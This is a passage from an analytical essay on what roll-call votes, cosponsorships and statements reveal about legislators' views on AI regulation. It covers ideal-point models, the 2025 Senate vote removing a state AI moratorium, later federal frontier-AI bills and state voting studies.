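| 2 | Other close single-issue vote | No other provision can explain it | Party pressure may explain it |
| 3 | Amendment on the AI provision | It separates that provision from the rest of the package | Members may be trying to save or sink the whole bill |
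| 4 | Confidential survey | It can ask about each provision without publicity | Few may answer, and the answers have no consequences |
| 5 | Early cosponsorship | The legislator volunteers before the result is clear | It costs little, and on a package it covers every part |
| 6 | Lopsided single-issue vote | No other provision can explain it | Members may be joining a settled majority |
| 7 | Final vote on a package | The legislator accepts the whole | It can't show which parts they wanted |

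This ranking is a judgement and depends partly on the question. A confidential survey would be the best guide to a whole chamber's views if most members answered it, but very few answered the one by Jacobson and her co-authors.

### Why a few AI votes cannot produce an AI score

Political scientists often use roll calls to estimate an ideal point for each legislator, which is the position in a space of possible policies that the legislator likes best. In the usual one-dimensional version, the space is a line from left to right. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that legislators tend to vote for whichever outcome is closer to their ideal point, with some random error. The probability that a legislator votes yes is

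P(yes) = Φ(βx − α)

Here x is the legislator's ideal point, α measures how hard the proposal is to support, and β measures how sharply the vote separates legislators at one end of the line from those at the other. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Educational testers use the same model, with students in place of legislators and exam questions in place of votes.

The ideal points and the features of the proposals are both unknown in advance. With n legislators, m votes and d dimensions, the model has nd + m(d + 1) unknowns. A Senate with 100 members and 534 non-unanimous votes therefore has 1,168 unknowns in one dimension and 1,802 in two.

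Suppose a researcher wants the second dimension to measure views on AI, but only five of the votes concern AI. Five yes-or-no votes can produce at most 32 patterns among 100 senators. If three were nearly unanimous, the other two could sort most senators into at most four groups. If those two votes were on packages, the groups might reflect views on child safety or military spending. The same problem arises if a database counts a state budget as an AI vote because one clause funds an AI office. Clinton and colleagues also warn against using estimates that assume sincere voting to study logrolling, which produces many packages.

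A small set of votes can sometimes be enough for the simpler task of placing legislators on the liberal–conservative line. Kisaalita (2020) studied the ratings that interest groups give to members of Congress and found that small subsets of votes don't necessarily give inconsistent estimates of those positions. But the groups' political motives influenced which votes they chose. A scorecard of AI votes would have the same weakness, since an advocacy group could make a legislator look better or worse by including or leaving out a single package.

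More votes on AI might not reveal what legislators want while the parties are so far apart. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, simulated legislatures in which members' views varied on up to fifteen dimensions. When the parties were far enough apart on even a few of them, standard methods found only one or two. Legislators may therefore have distinct views on AI even if a score based on all roll calls shows no separate AI dimension. Aldrich and his co-authors recommend analysing each party separately, which could reveal a split among Republicans over state AI laws but would leave only about half as many legislators to compare on each vote.

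### Packages as compromises

Defenders of packages can point out that A and B behaved reasonably in Example 2. Each accepted a loss of 2 in return for a gain of 5, and separate votes would have left both with nothing. If the three legislators' gains and losses are comparable, the package is worth 4 in total, compared with 2 for either part alone and 0 for no law. C loses, but C would also lose from many ordinary laws passed by majority vote.

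Some packages benefit everyone who votes on them. Suppose three legislators each offer a proposal, one of which concerns AI safety. Each legislator gains 5 from their own proposal and loses 2 from each of the others. Every proposal would fail 1–2 alone, but the package gives each legislator a net gain of 1 and passes 3–0. All three sincerely prefer the package to no law, but their votes don't show that all three support AI safety. In a Senate with little floor time and a 60-vote threshold, such a deal may also be the only way to pass an AI provision that matters greatly to a few members and little to the rest.

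Legislators have some reason to keep such deals, because they will need each other's votes again. Casella and Macé describe a model by Carrubba and Volden in which sufficiently patient legislators keep supporting one another's proposals, since anyone who breaks a deal loses support for their own later proposals. That could stop A from voting to repeal the AI rules in Example 2, but in Example 1 A and B owe C nothing, because they passed the package without C's vote. Even the bargain in Example 2 depends on A staying in office, since A's successor would have made no promise to B.

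## The 99–1 Senate vote on state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package containing much of President Trump's domestic agenda. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. A version of the moratorium had seemed likely to pass only hours earlier, and its main advocate in the Senate voted to remove it. Supporters of state regulation still took the result as a sign that both parties were on their side.

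### The House vote

The House text would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", with some exceptions. States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced most of them until 2035.

The House passed the package by a single vote on May 22. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), leaders finished the 1,037-page text at 10:40 the night before, leaving members eight hours to read it. Republicans had been arguing mostly about taxes, defence, immigration and climate programmes.

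Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote on June 3 that she "did not know about this section" and would have voted no if she had. She had thought she "was voting on taxes, energy, and border security", according to MeriTalk. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and considered it dangerous because people had "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, also regretted his vote, but because of a clause that limited judges' power to punish contempt of court.

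Democrats had objected to the AI clause during the debate, so members had some chance to learn about it. The Times also called the size of a bill a "politically expedient excuse" that House Republicans often used. Still, an AI scorecard based on that roll call would have listed Greene as a supporter of a moratorium she opposed. The package passed by one vote, so a no from Greene would have defeated it that morning, though leaders could have dropped the clause and tried again. Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Speaker Mike Johnson considered the moratorium vital for national security and suggested that it would stay.

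### The broadband condition

The Senate's Byrd rule required the moratorium to be tied to the federal budget, and a flat ban on enforcing state laws had little connection to it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. His committee's text of June 5 added $500 million to the federal broadband programme and would have required states that wanted a share to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded after some revisions that the provision complied.

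A state could apparently keep its AI laws by turning down the new money, and Insurance Journal (2025) described the Senate version as limiting access only to the new fund. Opponents thought it also put the programme's existing $42 billion at risk. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, explained the risk in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The commerce secretary had to approve each state's broadband plan and could refuse until the state accepted some of the new money and the moratorium that came with it.

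A later draft, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), gives her claim some support. If a state took new money and then broke the moratorium, the draft let officials take back "grant funds awarded" to it, without limiting this to the new money.

### Who opposed the moratorium

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the provision. So did 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. Many of them defended state authority in general, but they also objected specifically to Congress stopping state rules without writing any of its own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that opposes age checks for chatbots, raised the same objection.

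Parents who blamed chatbots and social media for their children's deaths also campaigned against the moratorium. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, wrote that it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Tennessee's music industry wanted to protect the state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against AI copies of a performer's voice. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers, feared the moratorium would stop states from protecting jobs from automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it, according to The Markup.

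On the right, the activist Mike Davis called the provision "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" on Steve Bannon's show, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, also wanted the provision removed from the package.

AI safety advocates belonged to this coalition, but concern about catastrophic risk did not unite it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, compiled by Cantwell's staff, contains 13 statements against the final compromise. They mention children, robocalls, self-driving cars and jobs, but none mentions a catastrophe caused by AI. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned about the amendment's effect on child-safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Cantwell's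 staff may have picked the statements most likely to sway undecided senators, but that would suggest they thought other harms were more persuasive than catastrophic risk.

Supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. They wanted one set of national rules and worried about losing ground to China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Cruz in May that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also backed the provision, partly to stop Democratic states from passing comprehensive AI laws, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*.

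### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, was an early opponent of the moratorium. On June 29 she announced a deal with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and allowed certain kinds of state law to stay in force, including laws on child safety, sexual images of children, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

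To be exempt, a law had to be "generally applicable", meaning that it did not single out AI, and had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". More than 130 organisations argued in a joint letter that many recent state laws burden AI systems by design, because legislators wrote them to address problems that AI had created. Companies could therefore have challenged nearly any of them in court. Cantwell gave the example of robocall laws, which in some states restrict automatic dialling machines but not people who dial by hand, and so might not count as generally applicable.

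A frontier safety law like SB 53, which California passed three months later, would have had almost no chance of an exemption, because it applies only to AI developers and requires them to document their safety practices. The draft specifically barred documentation requirements aimed at AI. California could have enforced the law before mid-2030 only by staying out of the new fund, if Lutnick had allowed that. Cruz had offered protection to children and performers, whose causes Blackburn had championed for years, but nothing to people worried about catastrophic risk. If the exemptions had been worded more tightly, child-safety groups and musicians might have accepted the deal and left the coalition.

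Blackburn abandoned the deal late on June 30, less than 36 hours after announcing it. She said in a statement quoted by the trade publication CFO Dive that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". According to IAPP, the letter from the 130 organisations appears to have changed her mind, and she withdrew when Cruz would not remove the wording about burdens. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* gives more weight to Bannon and others, who contacted her office in outrage. Both accounts may be right, since the letter gave her a specific reason to withdraw and pressure from Bannon and his allies made it politically harder to stay in.

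### The vote of July 1

The Senate voted after 4 a.m., during a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Cruz called up the compromise and said that it would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He told senators that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He then withdrew the compromise, said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested a voice vote on Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment to remove the whole provision, but Blackburn asked for a roll call.

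Without her request, there would have been no 99–1 tally. Cruz's withdrawal also meant that senators voted on removing the older ten-year version, not on the compromise, so a senator who would have accepted five years and some exemptions could still vote to remove it. The amendment struck the $500 million along with the moratorium, which gave senators who disliked the spending a reason to support it.

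Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune both voted to remove Cruz's provision. The result was already settled by then, so their votes are weak evidence of what they wanted.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote. He did not speak in the short debate beforehand. He had announced that he would not seek re-election, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but he was speaking generally, not about AI. Tillis also voted no on all nine roll calls that followed, including final passage, so he may have been refusing to help amend a bill he opposed. That is only a guess, because nearly all Republicans also voted no on six of the nine.

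Later that day the Senate split 50–50 on the whole package, and Vice President Vance broke the tie. Tillis, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Susan Collins of Maine were the only Republicans to vote against it. One more Republican no vote would have defeated it, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that leaders still lacked the votes they needed at 6 a.m. They therefore had good reason to drop a provision that several of their members disliked. Greene had also threatened to vote no if the bill returned to the House with the moratorium in it. The House passed the Senate's version 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

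### An estimate of firm Republican opponents

Republican senators' statements from before the deal collapsed are better evidence of their views than the roll call, because the outcome was still open when they made them. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Paul, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent opponents. Townhall carried a report that Kevin Cramer of North Dakota also opposed Cruz's proposal, and News From The States wrote that Jerry Moran of Kansas was expected to vote against it.

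| Senator | Public position | Firm opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Called the House version "really terrible policy" and signed a letter against the provision | Yes |
| Paul | Joined the opponents by June 12 and signed the letter | Yes |
| Johnson | Among the most ardent opponents in June | Yes |
| Cramer | Against Cruz's proposal, in one report | Probably |
| Moran | Expected to vote against the moratorium, in one report | Probably |
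| Collins | Co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, after the deal collapsed | Possibly |
| Blackburn | Opposed it, agreed to a compromise, then withdrew | No, her opposition was conditional |

By this estimate, three to six of the 53 Republican senators were firmly opposed, most likely five. Others may have objected privately. Axios reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules or worried about broadband grants. But some Republican senators told NOTUS they agreed that a patchwork of state laws would be a problem, so it would be a mistake to count every silent senator as an opponent.

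If all 47 Democrats and only the three most certain Republicans had opposed the compromise, the Senate would have split 50–50, and Vance could have broken the tie to pass it. Once Blackburn changed sides, opponents had 51 votes, enough to remove the moratorium. On that count, her decision settled the result, and the other 48 votes for removal were not needed.

If Cramer and Moran were also firm opponents, the compromise would have lost 48 to 52 even with Blackburn's support. Cruz's claim that it would have passed easily would then be wrong, unless he had won over some of the five or found Democratic votes. He may have done so, since most of the known objections were to the ten-year version. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the deal, also thought the moratorium "might have survived" hours before the vote.

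### Consensus or a failed bargain

Cantwell said after the vote that senators had come together to say "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, said the result reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties (Gross 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*).

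The opposition outside the Senate supports part of this reading. Seventeen Republican governors criticised a provision in their president's most important bill while it still had a good chance of passing. The Senate had also taken at least 45 votes in that session without adopting any other amendment, so Republicans were not routinely accepting changes. Many state officials in both parties clearly did not want Congress to stop them from enforcing AI laws without offering anything in return.

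But Cruz's account of a lost bargain explains the size of the majority better. By the estimate above, fewer than one in eight Republican senators firmly opposed the moratorium, yet 52 of the 53 voted to remove it once it had lost. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the same senators might well have narrowly approved a five-year moratorium, and nobody would have spoken of a consensus. The vote is even weaker evidence of support for any particular state law, since a senator could want states to regulate deepfakes but dislike California's approach to frontier models.

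Blackburn did not oppose preemption in principle, but she wanted federal laws in place first. On the day of the vote, she said that until "Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework, "we can't block states from standing in the gap" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). A week earlier, she had told Axios (2025) that she was willing to work with Cruz to keep states free to act "until we have a national standard in place for regulating AI".

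Senator Marsha Blackburn added the NO FAKES Act to her list of laws she wanted Congress to pass in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025), an article her office published on July 7. She wrote that Congress could later choose the best state approaches and make them national standards. Nothing on the list concerns catastrophic risk, so if Congress passed those laws, Blackburn could support overriding state frontier laws without contradicting her earlier statements. Sponsors of later federal packages tried to strike bargains of that kind. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had not given up either. "We're still gonna work it," he said after the Senate vote.

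## Federal AI packages since the 99–1 vote

The moratorium had threatened something that nearly every group with a stake in state AI laws cared about. After July 2025, sponsors of preemption left more of those laws in place or attached preemption to bills that preemption's opponents wanted.

### The defence bill of 2025

The first new attempt at preemption offered opponents very little. In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the annual defence bill, and President Trump urged Congress to pass it there or as a separate bill. Attaching it to the defence bill was meant to win the votes of members who disliked preemption but would not vote down the whole bill over it.

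Much of the coalition from the summer re-formed. Governors DeSantis of Florida and Sanders of Arkansas objected to the provision, as did 36 state attorneys general. In early December Scalise said leaders would look elsewhere to place it, and Congress passed the defence bill without it. Leaders will include an unpopular clause in a must-pass bill only if they believe it won't endanger the bill, and the governors and attorneys general had given them reason to doubt that. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11.

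### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal AI law it wanted. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control of zoning for data centres and of their own use of AI in policing and schools. But they could not regulate AI development, which the framework called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

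The framework's exemptions included something that mattered to parents' groups, to consumer advocates and to local opponents of data centres. State frontier safety laws were not exempt, because they regulate developers. Under the framework, people worried about catastrophic risk would therefore give up the most.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act the same month. It combined preemption of state rules on catastrophic risk with versions of the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which she had wanted Congress to pass first. It would also impose federal duties on AI developers and repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

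Parents and performers had good reasons to like this bargain. Technology companies had much less reason to like it, even though they wanted preemption most, because they would have traded state rules for a greater risk of lawsuits. The draft has not become law.

### Preemption and the Kids Online Safety Act

In mid-2026, supporters of preemption tried to combine it with the Kids Online Safety Act, which had near-unanimous support in the Senate. This could have won votes that preemption lacked, because a senator who liked the child-safety half would have found the combined bill hard to oppose, as legislator A did in the examples of package votes.

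The two parts of the deal were poorly matched, however, because the act mainly concerns social media, while states are writing rules for chatbots. Parents who accepted it could lose future state protections against chatbots. Neither the act nor preemption has become law.

By September, some prominent family groups were unwilling to make such a trade. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies joined AI safety groups and consumer groups such as Public Citizen in signing a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They wanted binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They called extra rules on chatbots for children worthwhile but did not make them a condition of their support.

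### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities, had motivated her.

On June 4 they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, joined by two more members of each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that combined several subjects. It would have:

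- overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years
- required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits
- addressed AI's effects on workers
- renewed, through fiscal 2035, a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability

Preemption probably appealed to companies and many Republicans, the audits to Democrats worried about powerful models, and the workforce provisions to labour. Businesses wanted the cybersecurity law renewed, but a long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of objections to the federal agency that handles cybersecurity.

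The draft's rules for frontier models were in some ways stronger than any state law. They required two audits a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while Illinois requires one. Penalties could reach $1 million per day. The revenue threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk closely resembled those in state laws.

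Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. But those states would have lost the power to change the rules. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Earlier that week, ARI had begun advertising in Massachusetts, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but didn't think this justified blocking state AI laws.

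Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, given the draft's audits and penalties. The draft also exempted from preemption state rules on what companies do "upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

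But development and deployment are hard to separate. A state could still require a chatbot to refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis line. If the state required developers to test models for harm to children before release, a company could argue that it was regulating development. Another critic, quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, objected that preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal testing system it relied on did not yet exist.

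Tech Oversight also published polls in which 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents and 63 percent of Trahan's opposed weakening state AI protections. The polls probably overstate the opposition, because an advocacy group commissioned them and asked about "efforts to weaken" the laws. They still gave Trahan, whose party was already objecting, a reason to worry.

The sponsors also had trouble with the White House. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Although the president wanted preemption, the audits that helped Democrats accept it therefore made the package harder to sell to him.

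### The first FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier provisions out of the draft and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six members as sponsors. The new bill left out the cybersecurity renewal and the workforce provisions, so none of the six had needed them to support the frontier provisions, though the sponsors may have hoped the omitted sections would attract other members.

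The bill sets duties by a developer's revenue and AI spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, must also hire a licensed independent verifier.

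The FRONTIER Act's verifier goes further than the Illinois compliance audit by assessing whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Violations can cost $10 million a day.

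The July bill narrowed preemption to new state obligations on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. States could still pass laws protecting minors and regulate companies that use AI. Trahan's office nevertheless said the preemption clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The office's summary gives no expiration date for the clause.

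These changes won over some critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the audits. ARI was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Encode's praise was not an endorsement of preemption either, since the group signed the September letter asking Congress to preserve state authority.

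The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, pushed for committee action in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

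Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described a reported Senate bill from Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar as far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the November election to push through their own bill.

### Trahan's revision and its rivals

On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, Trahan outlined a new FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in place. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a new category of catastrophic risk. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but he isn't formally a sponsor.

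The day before Trahan's announcement, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposed that California be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start working with legislators on the recommendations in January. These plans made it more important whether federal law set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Trahan's July bill could have blocked much of a new state system of audits and reporting, whereas her November version would let California go beyond the federal rules.

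Two other bills also leave stronger state laws in place. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, and would use independent organisations to evaluate models. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that a law was needed to make such monitoring mandatory for every company.

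The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards before release or internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. It could require people to oversee AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

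In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said the bill gives companies clear rules and "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". A Utah Republican could defend these reasons at home. Her position resembles that of Governor Cox, who supports both a federal frontier framework and state rules on chatbots. It also suggests that leaving state laws alone can attract some Republicans, even if it loses others.

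*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the table's source for the three current bills, and Trahan's office and Roll Call are the sources for the earlier ones.

| Proposal | Main federal power | State frontier laws | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Audits and daily penalties | Overridden for three years | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent verification and temporary emergency orders | Overridden | 3 |
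| FRONTIER Act, November | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Stronger laws remain | 0 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Stronger laws remain | 0 |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators, binding standards and limits on the pace of development | Stronger laws remain | 1 |

All three current bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would let states add their own requirements, so defenders of states' rights have less reason to resist its licensing than a system that overrode state rules. However, the federal regulator could still refuse to license a model that a state would have permitted.

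The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Someone who thinks current development is likely to end in catastrophe could prefer this ban to any system of audits. But it would not satisfy a legislator who wants safer models and continued development, and the new department would put off fiscal conservatives. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which overlaps with the limits in the SAFE AI draft.

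### Chip controls in the 2026 defence bill

Members of both parties are trying to add stricter export controls on advanced chips to this year's defence bill. They want to keep computing power from China, so the controls fit a military bill better than preemption did. The controls can also unite people who fear Chinese military power with people who want to slow the spread of dangerous models.

A scandal over Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, strengthened the push. It concerned the company's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia said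 it had since stopped shipments of its H200 chips to China.

Congress was still considering the controls on December 3, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before moving ahead, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If the controls pass, the vote will be little evidence of support for domestic safety rules, since a member could vote yes because of China, because of the Nvidia scandal or because the bill pays the armed forces.

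### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, while Congress debated these bills, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with the administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

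The accord is faster than legislation, since most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after passage and Illinois audits start in 2028. But a voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, and they can withdraw without breaking a statute. A president can also stop asking for compliance. The accord doesn't give injured people a right to sue, and it can't override state law. ARI and its allies wrote in the September letter, before the accord, that similar promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

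Federal pressure can make a nominally voluntary system less voluntary in practice. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners in mid-2026 at the government's request and released it broadly only after the administration approved. Five Democratic senators then complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

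A law could protect companies from that kind of pressure. The July FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A company could demand a hearing where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. AI companies that dislike strict rules might still prefer them to a president's unwritten ones, which gives safety advocates something to offer them besides preemption.

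### Which ties gained support

No package that would override state frontier laws has reached a floor vote since July 2025, so sponsorship and public statements are the best available evidence of support. Preemption attracted Obernolte and two other Republicans to a bill with strong audits, but it drove away unions, consumer groups and many House Democrats. A narrower version won cautious praise from groups that had reason to defend SB 53. When Trahan dropped preemption, she lost her Republican sponsors, at least for now. The election may also have affected both sides' willingness to compromise, so dropping preemption may not be the only reason she lost them.

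That loss will still matter to Trahan in the new Congress, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the number needed to end debate, and Trump can veto a bill. Maloy's support shows that a bill can win a Republican vote without preemption, but one House member's support is little evidence that four senators would do the same.

A few narrow AI bills have received single-issue floor votes. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act 409 to 2 in April 2025, though that law also covers intimate images made without AI. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026 by unanimous consent, which records no individual positions. The Associated Press reported that the House passed a bill in September on who pays for the electricity that data centres use. Neither chamber has held such a vote on a safety requirement for frontier models. The 99–1 vote came closer to isolating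 preemption than any later vote has, though that amendment also removed broadband money.

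## What state legislative records show

State legislators vote on many more AI bills than members of Congress do, so their records should show more clearly how each party treats AI. But as in Congress, some of the bills that researchers count as AI bills also cover other subjects, so a vote on one may not reflect a legislator's position on AI.

### Roll calls from 2019 to 2022

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues collected final-passage votes on state AI bills, all cast before ChatGPT's release. They started with 181 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed as AI-related. States had enacted only 27 of them, and the researchers found final votes on 32 bills.

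Two people read each bill and sorted it into one of two groups. A bill counted as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI, banned illegal discrimination or promoted equal opportunity. Colorado's limits on facial recognition fell into this group. Many of the other bills concerned economic growth. A Utah law, for example, set up joint AI projects between universities and companies.

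The main models cover 3,003 votes, each by one legislator on one bill. On consumer-protection bills, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican, a gap of about 16 percentage points. More conservative legislators were also less likely to support these bills, even after accounting for party. On the other AI bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect, so Republicans' lower support for consumer protection did not come with clearly higher support for AI development.

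The 16-point estimate compares a Democrat and a Republican with the same left–right score. Few such pairs exist in real legislatures, so the overall difference between the parties was probably larger. Still, a Republican with an 84 percent chance of voting yes is hard to describe as an opponent of AI regulation. However, bills that reach a final vote usually pass, and the roll calls omit any bills that party conflict stopped earlier.

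The researchers also asked whether the parties were moving apart. They used an index of party voting that Stuart Rice developed in the 1920s. In its usual form, the comparison takes each party's share of yes votes minus its share of no votes, and halves the difference between the two parties:

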